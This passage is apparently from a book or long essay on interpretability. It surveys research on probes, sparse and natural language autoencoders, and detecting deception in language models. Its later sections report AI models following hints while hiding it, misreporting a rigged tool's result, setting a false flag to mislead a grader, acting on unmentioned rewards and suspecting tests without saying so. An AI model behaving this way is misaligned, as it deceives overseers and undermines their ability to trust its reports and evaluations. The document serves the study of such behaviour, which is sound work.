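A reconstruction error matters only if it removes information people need. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the practical task of detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which learn a single direction from labelled examples.

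The data included harmful requests with text added to get around a model's safeguards, and requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a harmful passage. The researchers used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 similar ones for testing. They also tested on 3,850 examples that came from other sources and used other tricks, such as asking for the harmful passage in capital letters.

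The linear probe read the activations of Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. The probe's score, which is the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and similar test data and 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single autoencoder direction couldn't fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 directions could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. The researchers had expected them to do better there, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

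They also trained linear probes on the reconstructed states, which shows what the autoencoder lost. The table gives how much worse these probes performed than probes on the original states.

| Autoencoder | Training data | Similar test data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The drop was about 27 times as large on new data as on similar data for the original autoencoder, and 16 times as large for the one with further training. A researcher who tested only on similar data would have concluded that the reconstruction kept nearly everything relevant to harmful intent.

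The autoencoders did help clean the data. One of the directions that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this imbalance before the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probes too.

Other results mostly agree. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods matched autoencoders, including at finding accidental patterns in data, but they didn't rule out that autoencoders could be useful for other tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. However, Smith and colleagues cite a study of biology-related misuse in which autoencoder features had a slight advantage.

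Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the comparison didn't test the main claims about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a network's concepts might not help a probe that uses only a few of them do better on new data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that such a large gap still suggested the autoencoders hadn't found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the network or because the autoencoders were bad. Marks's objection seems right about the probes that use few directions, but it is weaker for the probes on reconstructed states, which could use every direction and still lost accuracy.

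Marks also thinks interpretability is most valuable where no labelled data can separate two mechanisms. One of his examples is the difference between a model telling people what they believe is correct and telling them what it believes is correct, which is also the difference between the answering machine's routes. A linear probe needs correctly labelled examples of each route. Labelled examples are easy to get for harmful requests but hard to get for a network whose honest and dishonest answers look the same. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise if people put enough effort into creating the data.

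More recent evidence is mixed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave sparse autoencoders to an AI agent that had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The agent found features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but the autoencoders didn't reliably help it find the motive behind them. In another case, such features helped confirm why a model had ignored a tool's result.

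### Turning a state into text and back

That paper is mainly about a different kind of autoencoder, whose code is ordinary English. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the second copy is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the text directly. Training therefore treats the text as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

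Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text, record its activation h at one layer and scale it to length 1.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer in place of a word, and have it write an explanation z of four or five short passages.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which produces a vector AR(z).
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and reward the verbalizer for explanations that led to small errors.

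The error, or loss, is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where E is an average over activations and explanations. Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

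The loss does not require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on a Claude model's summaries of the source text, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style of the summaries.

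The explanations also became more informative on the researchers' other tests, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy at identifying known properties of the source text rose from 83% to 86%. This model's autoencoder had a lower score throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests. This comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in other ways, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of usefulness.

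### Hidden codes and invented details

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that hides information in the text from human readers. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. If the wording or order had carried a code, the reconstruction score should have dropped sharply. It dropped only a little, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting the explanations to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but this also removed ordinary information. The researchers concluded there was little evidence of hidden codes.

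Paraphrasing can't detect every code, however, because a good paraphrase keeps false claims as well as true ones. Suppose a verbalizer described every state of the answering machine in which c = 1 as "follows the listener's wish" and every state in which c = 0 as "reports its own finding". Both descriptions would be false, but the reconstructor could learn the reversed meanings and rebuild c perfectly. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French would not lower the score.

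*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this general kind in small networks trained on artificial stories and market scenes, where the true content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false claims. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the separate reconstructor wasn't simply worse. The experiment shows that such codes can form, but not how common they are in large models.

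Dingeto also examined a natural language autoencoder for Qwen 2.5, an open model with seven billion parameters. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes clearly lowered the score. That 2% is a lower bound, because the test often missed information known to be present. Paraphrasing left the score high, but hiding the main words made it collapse, so the score depended mostly on the general topic. The activations may not have contained many of the specific facts, since a probe recovered them about a third as accurately as the topic.

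Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but not consistently enough to tell whether a single claim was true. Anthropic advises people to read the explanations for their themes and confirm the findings in other ways.

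These checks concern claims about the source text, which a reader can compare with the text itself. A reader can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and it isn't known whether the themes in those claims are equally reliable.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in the explanations produced by four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Some unsupported claims might still describe something in the activation, such as the model's prediction of what comes next, so the figures probably overstate how often the explanations are wrong about the model.

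Yet the same explanations were informative enough that another language model, given only an explanation and ten possible continuations of the source text, picked the right continuation 97% to 99% of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this success doesn't show that the explanations are accurate. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation without accurately describing what the activation does, and reconstruction tests only for identification. Similarly, a passport number identifies a person without describing what they do for a living.

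Two studies differ on whether training makes the false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the reconstruction score (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). The studies used different models and judges, and the index does not separate unsupported claims from bad writing. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either study.

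### Why variance explained measures size

Even if every claim in an explanation were true, the explanation could score well by describing the wrong things. Suppose a network stores the answering machine's finding and the listener's wish as two numbers, each 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and all four combinations are equally likely. An explanation that gives only the finding leaves two possible states. Guessing their midpoint recovers the finding exactly and sets the wish to 0, so the fraction of variance explained is 0.5.

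Now suppose the explanation specifies only whether the finding and the wish agree. This also leaves two possible states, so it also provides one bit of information. If they disagree, the state is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), whose midpoint is (0, 0), the average of all four states. If they agree, the midpoint is the same. The score is therefore 0, and a verbalizer would get no credit for mentioning a conflict between what the machine has found and what the listener wants to hear.

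Lek and colleagues give an equivalent example and prove more generally that, for activations of length 1, the best achievable score depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. In the example, a noisy copy might leave (1, 1) and (1, −1) as the most likely states, and knowing that the finding and the wish disagree would then show which one is right. For one model, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, with about the same usefulness. But it still rewards any text that helps recover the activation, so it doesn't guarantee true explanations.

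If the network stores a safety-relevant variable as a separate number, an explanation that mentions the variable scores higher, by an amount that depends on the variable's size and how often it changes. Suppose c represents whether the listener can check, and the network's state moves a distance s along a separate direction when c changes. If a share p of listeners can't check, the variance along this direction is s²p(1 − p). The table shows how much the score falls if an explanation omits c and gets everything else right, for a total variance of 1 and s = 0.1.

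| Share of listeners who can't check | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0025 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000001 |

Even in the first row, omitting c lowers the score by far less than the 0.2 to 0.4 that natural language autoencoders leave unexplained, which could hold at least 80 components of that size. Yet c decides the machine's answer whenever the finding and the wish differ. Later layers can multiply a small difference by large weights, and the score doesn't measure what those layers do. A description can also score higher by including a large component that has no effect, such as the inert gender neuron in the grammar example. A high score is good evidence that a description keeps most of the variation in the states, but the part it loses could still include the route.

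A better test of importance is to put the reconstructed state back into the network and compare its outputs with the original's, as the researchers did with GPT-4. This test includes the effects of the later layers, but the result is again usually an average. Suppose one listener in 10,000 can't check, and the reconstruction always sets c to its average value, almost exactly 1. The machine will then output its own finding every time. Its outputs will match the original's on 99.99% of questions but differ every time the original gives a false answer.

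Dingeto proposes changing the network instead of its description. During training, additional linear predictors keep chosen content readable from the activations, and a separate probe then checks the claims in an explanation. In a test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, an adversary added false claims to explanations while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the score's penalty for false claims. The probe still scored 0.95 at distinguishing true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance. For a model trained without the predictors, the score was 0.51. But the method protects only content chosen in advance. It would keep c readable only if the developers already knew that it mattered whether the listener could check.

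## Honest and dishonest routes to the same answer in language models

Unlike the answering machine, a language model has no labelled variable for its route, and its network might retain no information about how it reached an answer once it has one. In that case, no partition of its states could separate an honest answer from a dishonest one with the same wording. Experiments since 2025 suggest that models' internal states often still differ by route, at least in situations that researchers set up. There is less evidence on whether this difference affects what the models do.

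Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a *chain of thought*. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine (2026) that it "isn't necessarily faithful to what's going on" inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a harmless example. To add 36 and 59, the company's model Claude combined one path that estimated the sum with another that worked out its last digit. When someone asked how it had got the correct answer, 95, it instead described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1.

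### Calculating, guessing and working backwards

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as it worked on three problems. The first required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute. The second required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. The third required the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4.

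The researchers traced the model's steps with *attribution graphs*. To make each graph, they replaced much of the network with a substitute built from 30 million features, many of which stand for recognisable ideas. Only a few features are active at once. They copied the attention patterns from the original network's run on the same prompt and added corrections for the substitute's errors. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the other features and the output. Finally, they removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand, so the finished graph is itself a coarse model.

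For the square root, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, and the model answered 0.8. For the cosine, the user had given a hint of 4, and the model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph led from these two numbers to features for dividing 4 by 5, and the model gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

The model gave 0.8 both as the square root of 0.64 and as the cosine of 23,423. It calculated the square root, but the cosine was just the number needed to reach the user's answer. If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which also rounds to 0.8. A partition by stated value would put the two cases in the same cell, just as the partition by output merged the answering machine's lucky true answer in (1,1,0) with the honest one in (1,1,1).

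Lindsey and colleagues tested the backwards route by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, its reasoning wavered a little but always reached the correct result. This second test changes only the prompt, so it can reveal a dependence on the hint without access to the network's state.

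The evidence about guessing is weaker. When the model had no hint about the cosine, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but it captures only part of what the network does. The researchers note that the model might, for example, have favoured certain digits because cosines of random angles are usually close to 1 or −1.

These cases show that a network can keep the routes separate, but not how often it does. Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and for these problems they already had a clear idea of what to look for. Anthropic says that understanding a graph takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs also don't explain why the model paid attention to the hint, because the method copies the attention patterns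 without explaining them. For the answering machine, this would be like discovering that an answer came from the listener's wish without finding c, the variable that selected that route.

### Motivated and aligned answers

Studying a larger set of cases requires a way to label routes without drawing a graph for each. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to exam-style questions and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned using them. The models often left the hints out of their explanations.

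Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used similar hints to find out whether a model's activations reveal what its explanation leaves out. They studied the open models Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The multiple-choice questions covered general knowledge (MMLU), science (ARC-Challenge), algebra (AQuA) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). The models answered each question without a hint and then with a hint towards each possible choice. There were three kinds of hint.

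| Hint | How the prompt suggests choice A |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | It adds that an expert indicates the answer is A |
| Consistency | It includes an earlier reply, presented as the model's own, that gives A |
| Metadata | It contains a tag that marks A as the correct choice |

A response is *motivated* if the model gives the hinted choice but chose something else without the hint. It is *aligned* if the model gives the hinted choice both times, and *resistant* if the model keeps a different answer despite the hint. Consistency hints produced the most motivated responses and metadata hints the fewest. The models resisted hints most often in algebra, and hints swayed them most easily on common-sense questions.

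Motivated and aligned responses end in the same answer, so the final answer can't distinguish them. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on the model's activations to tell them apart. For the sycophancy and metadata hints, they excluded every response whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They compared the probes with a text monitor, the small language model GPT-5-nano, which received the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint.

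Probes that read the activations before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as the monitor with the full text. Probes that read them at the end of the reasoning outperformed the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In one case, Qwen switched from A to B after a metadata hint and wrote a justification for B that didn't mention the hint. The monitor classified the response as unaffected by the hint, while the probe gave it a score of 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

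The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which learned from thousands of labelled examples while the monitor had only instructions. A more capable monitor might also have done better. The comparison is still good evidence that the activations contain information about the hint's effect that GPT-5-nano couldn't get from the text.

The researchers also tested the early probes on the harder task of distinguishing motivated responses from all others, including resistant ones. Averaged over question sets or kinds of hint, their scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, on the same scale used for the harmful-intent probes, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

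### What the labels leave merged

The motivated label is counterfactual because it depends on what the model does when the hint is absent, so it can be wrong about the route in a single case. We can treat the hint as the wish, w, of the answering machine's listener, and assume that the machine outputs its own finding, o, when there is no hint. The labels then sort the eight states (o, w, c) as follows.

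| Label | States |
|---|---|
| Motivated | (0,1,0), (1,0,0) |
| Resistant | (0,1,1), (1,0,1) |
| Aligned | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) |

The aligned group contains both the honest and the dishonest route. In (1,1,0), the machine copies the wish, but removing the wish wouldn't change the answer because the finding happens to be the same. Keeping the output and the label gives six cells, the same six an experimenter gets by setting c to either value. These cells still group (1,1,0) with (1,1,1).

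An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-choice questions, the prompts hint at each choice equally often, and the model copies the hint 40% of the time, whatever it would otherwise have answered. The hint matches the model's own answer in 250 prompts. All 250 get the label "aligned", although the model copies the hint in 100 of them. In the other 750, it copies the hint 300 times and resists it 450 times.

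A perfect detector of copying would score only 0.8 at separating the motivated responses from the aligned ones, because it would correctly flag 100 aligned responses as copied, which would be mistakes according to the labels. A probe could score 1 without detecting copying, because both kinds of response match the hint and the label depends only on whether the model would have answered differently without it. The probe needs only to compare w with o, without any information about c. A high score therefore shows that the network's state contains information about a conflict between the hint and the model's own answer, but doesn't show that it contains information about the route.

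The harder task tests the route better, because a probe must distinguish motivated responses from resistant ones, and the hint conflicts with the model's own answer in both. But even there, a probe that detected only the conflict would score 0.68 in this example. Conflict detection could therefore explain the experiment's lower scores, though the higher ones are harder to explain this way.

The label can also be wrong in the other direction. If a model is nearly undecided, any extra text might change its answer, and the new answer might match the hint by chance. This is probably uncommon, because such changes should often lead to answers other than the hinted one, and Mirtaheri and Belkin found few such responses.

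The data partly remedy the first problem because each question appears with a hint towards every choice. If a model follows wrong hints on a question, its agreement with a hint towards its own answer is doubtful evidence that it found the answer independently. This check corresponds to setting w to 0 in (1,1,0).

### When the hint disappears and returns

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which choice a prompt had hinted at. For Qwen on the general knowledge questions with sycophancy hints, a probe on layer 20 was right 99% of the time at the start of the written reasoning. Its accuracy fell to near 25%, or chance level, in the middle of the reasoning and rose to 95% by the end, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

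The researchers suggest that the language model returns to the hint as it nears its answer. The low point doesn't mean that the language model had lost the hint, because the hint could be missing from the activations at one position and still be available from earlier ones. A coarse model built from a position in the middle of the reasoning would merge prompts with different hints just before the difference became visible again.

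The hint's reappearance in the network's activations is also weak evidence that it affected the answer, because probes could identify the hinted choice at the end of the reasoning even in responses that didn't follow the hint. For Qwen and Gemma, the probes were more than 86% accurate in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing.

All the probe results in this study are correlational. The researchers intervened on the prompt by adding and removing hints, which showed that hints change answers. But they didn't alter the features that the probes read, so the study leaves open whether those features help cause motivated reasoning.

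### Changing an answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, intervened on the direction their probes found. They used five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and four kinds of two-choice question. A simple probe predicted the final answer from the activations at the last position before the reasoning. For questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, it scored between 0.988 and 1.

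The scores for logical deduction were only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most there, raising the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90%. This suggests that the models often work out the answer to a logic problem as they write, but have an answer to an easier question before they start.

To test whether the probe's direction affected the answer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every position after the prompt. This reversed more than half of the answers. A large enough multiple of a random direction could also reverse up to about half, probably because it reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The probe's direction was more effective in every case, and the difference was greatest in the larger models.

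When this led a model to a wrong answer, its written reasoning often changed to support that answer with invented facts. In other cases the reasoning remained correct but the conclusion didn't follow from it, which suggests that the answer didn't depend on the written steps.

This is stronger evidence than a probe score, but it doesn't quite show that the models had fixed their answers in advance. The researchers kept pushing along the direction throughout the reasoning, so the results show only that the direction influences the answer at some point. They also had little success changing the answers of a model trained specifically to reason. And an early answer isn't necessarily dishonest, because a model can reach a finding first and explain it afterwards. The distinction between early and late answers is therefore different from the one between the answering machine's two routes.

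### The rigged calculator

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English text, to investigate a case from the tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. Its instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately.

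This case doesn't fit the labels for the answering machine very well. The answer was true and the model had found it itself, so it would count as honest under both the truth label and the route label. But the response misleadingly implied that the tool had produced the answer. To record this, a coarse model would need a variable for what the tool returned as well as one for the right answer.

According to the autoencoder's explanations, the model had computed 491 in advance and looked back at that value instead of using the tool's result. The explanations also mentioned deception and awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token (word or piece of a word) where the model misreported the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not been planning to deceive.

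That reading depends on keeping the token positions separate. In a 200-token response, for example, a plan to deceive could show at every token, while a discrepancy could show only at the answer.

| Summary of the response | Plan from the start | Only at the answer | No signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there signs of deception anywhere? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of tokens with signs | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
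| Are there signs before the answer? | Yes | No | No |

A model that records only whether deception appeared at any position would put this response in the same cell as a planned deception. A model that averages over the positions would make it almost identical to a response with no signs of deception, and one that covers only the earlier positions would hide the discrepancy completely. A model that records the position of the first sign separates this response from both the planned deception and the response with no signs.

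The absence of earlier signs is only moderate evidence that there was no plan, since the autoencoder can miss things. An attribution graph gave independent support for part of the account. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was processing the problem, and they influenced the reported answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output. Such a graph estimates causal influence mathematically, which is less direct than suppressing features and watching the answer change, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the cosine problem. It also traces only where the answer came from, and does not show what role the signs of deception played.

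### A false flag and an unmentioned reward

In another of Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, short commands that stand for longer sequences of instructions. It used one anyway, and its script set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The model's written output didn't explain why. The autoencoder's explanations described reasoning about a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead that grader.

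Anyone who checked the script could have found that the flag was false. The explanations add a possible reason for it, which matters because a careless model might have written the same line by mistake. But the explanations come from one training transcript, the evidence is correlational, and readers can't check claims about a model's reasoning against a source text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene in a simpler case that also involved unspoken reasoning about rewards. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without the formula.

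The researchers took the explanation of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They rebuilt an activation from each version of the explanation and added the difference to the model's state at that position. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably altered how the model represented the reward rather than just promoting certain outputs. This is good evidence that the unspoken information affected the answer, although the model's behaviour on this prompt was sensitive to small changes in the setup. A similar test would strengthen the case about the macro.

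### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

The answering machine reports its own finding only when the listener can check. A language model that behaved well only when it classified a situation as a test would pose a similar problem, because in tests it would look the same as a model that behaved well regardless.

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In the transcript that the researchers examined, Claude Opus 4.6 declined, and it didn't mention in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. However, the autoencoder's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A partition by behaviour would group this refusal with one by a model that believed the situation was real.

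Nobody can check directly what the model took the situation to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at whether signs of suspicion rose and fell when they should. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random positions in the model's responses and counted the transcript as suspicious if any of the 50 referred to a test. An automatic grader judged the explanations and agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations they graded by hand.

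In a comparison of 16 evaluations with ordinary use, only 2 of 50 transcripts from people using Anthropic's coding tool counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate of suspicious transcripts was above 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those, the model never mentioned a test in its output, so reading the text alone would have missed the difference.

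The researchers also steered the model along directions that represent being tested. In all six evaluations where they tried both directions, measured suspicion rose when they steered towards test awareness and fell when they steered away from it. Finally, they made the prompts in eleven evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a formal chemistry question into a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the drops were too small to distinguish from noise.

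Together these results are good evidence that the measure responds to something like suspicion of a test, but they don't show that it accurately estimates how many responses involve such suspicion. A transcript counts as suspicious if any of its 50 sampled positions does, which can exaggerate isolated errors. If one explanation in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as suspicious from these errors alone. The measure can also miss brief signs of suspicion. If suspicion shows at 20 of 4,000 positions, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them only about 22% of the time.

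The second problem seems to have occurred in the blackmail evaluation, where the model mentioned a test in its written output more often than the autoencoder detected suspicion. Random sampling explains part of this gap, because the mention takes up only a small part of a long response. But explanations at positions right next to the mention didn't show suspicion either, so the autoencoder can miss suspicion even where the model has just written it down. The same weakness is a reason for caution about the rigged calculator, where the argument that the model had no plan relied on the absence of earlier signs.

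A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. The researchers give two reasons against relying on this. When asked, the model can use the whole conversation to draw conclusions it may not have drawn at the time, and its reply is useful only if it is honest.

Anthropic had already changed its reporting because of this problem. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it left out the full results of some extreme scenarios, including blackmail (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often mentioned that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to be high in the remaining cases. It therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation.

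The steering experiments changed the suspicion to test the measure, so they don't show whether suspicion caused Claude Opus 4.6 to refuse blackmail. A model could suspect a test and still refuse for other reasons. To find out, researchers would have to reduce the suspicion in the blackmail scenario and see whether the model still refused. This corresponds to setting c to 0 in the answering machine.

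## Whether deception is one internal state or many

A partition can group any internal states, so a single cell called "deceptive" could include both a model that works backwards from a user's hint and a model that refuses blackmail because it suspects a test, since both seem to hide something. But the cell is useful for detection only if its members have something in common inside the network, so that examples of some help to recognise the rest. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they have less in common than early results implied.

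### Definitions that pick out different states

Researchers use the word "deception" in several ways. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) studies lying, which it defines as making a false statement while believing it to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is about *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers also classify role-play differently. When a model plays a flat-earther, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts its claims as lies because they contradict what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. Smith and colleagues doubt that role-play is deception, since an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool anyone.

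The answering machine outputs its finding o if the listener can check (c = 1) and the listener's wish w otherwise. If we treat o as its belief, it lies in two of its eight states, (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). But it arguably never deceives strategically, because nothing in it represents what the listener will come to believe. Smith and colleagues would call its behaviour *conditioned*, a term they adapt from research on animals. An opossum plays dead in response to a cue, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues want detectors for the second kind, which they call complex deception, because an AI could use it to defeat safety tests.

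It takes an experiment to tell deliberate deception from a conditioned habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit.

### What a detector has to find

A detector that learns from examples works on new cases only if they share something with those examples. Smith and colleagues point out that the shared element need not be the cause of the deception. Interrogation, for example, works to the extent that it does because people tend to be stressed when they lie. Today's language models struggle to carry out a complex deception without writing out the plan, so a monitor can look for the plan in their reasoning. Deception would be easiest to detect from activations if a feature were active whenever the model lied.

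The opposite extreme is a lookup table that stores a language model's reply to every prompt under scrambled codes. Some of the replies are lies by any behavioural standard. But the table does no reasoning, and the codes of the lies have no pattern, so a classifier trained on a million of them would do no better than chance on new ones. A person could spot a lie only by using their own knowledge of the right answer. The table isn't a realistic design, because it would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. It shows only that deceptive behaviour doesn't guarantee a common internal sign.

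Smith and colleagues also describe a less extreme case, in which a chess program often plays discovered attacks (moving one piece to open a line of attack for another) simply because its search keeps finding them. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if nothing in the program represents the concept "discovered attack". Smith and colleagues don't think current language models work quite this way, but models that reason in hidden activations instead of text might come closer.

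The answering machine has a related problem, although its lies follow a simple rule. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of o, w and c. Among listeners who can't check, the lies are (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), and the true answers are (0,0,0) and (1,1,0). Whatever the weights, the two lies' scores add up to the same total as the two true answers' scores, so no linear probe can rank both lies above both true answers. A probe that reads only c achieves 0.83, the best possible for a linear probe here, on the usual scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it can't distinguish a lie from a true answer to a listener who can't check. A lie is a mismatch between a belief and a statement, and a network doesn't have to store that mismatch anywhere. Reading o with one probe and comparing it with the output would catch every lie.

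### Early evidence for a common signal

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. Simple probes, built without any information about the trigger, detected the misbehaving state with scores above 99%. One probe used only the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?"

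These scores may reflect how the models acquired the behaviour, which Smith and colleagues suggest may be a conditioned reflex. When von Klinski and colleagues applied the yes-or-no recipe to false statements that Llama 3.3 70B made in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, it scored 0.549. When true and false answers followed the same role instructions, it scored 0.325, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. The test used a different model and a different kind of falsehood, so it doesn't refute the original result, but the recipe clearly doesn't detect falsehoods in general.

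Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, tested whether training a model on wrong answers is enough to leave a signal in its activations. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two versions with scores of at least 0.9997. In the original models, probes distinguished the same correct and wrong answers with scores of 0.73 to 0.84.

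The comparison is between two differently trained networks, however, so a probe could succeed by detecting which network it is applied to. Zolfaghari tested this with pairs of models trained on random material unrelated to honesty, and probes told those apart almost perfectly too. The direction that separated these pairs was nearly at right angles to the one for wrong answers, which suggests that detecting the network does not fully explain the original result. But on reworded questions the scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which is hard to reconcile with the probes' success on a separate set of exam questions that also had different wording. Zolfaghari does not claim that the models knew the right answers, so the study may not concern lying.

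*Rift* (2026) reports that in a small Qwen model, probes trained on lies about one subject scored perfectly on lies about another, across geography, science and history. The subject of a lie therefore made little difference. Because all the lies came from one template, the result leaves open whether the probes would also work on lies told for a different reason.

### Moving to a different kind of lie

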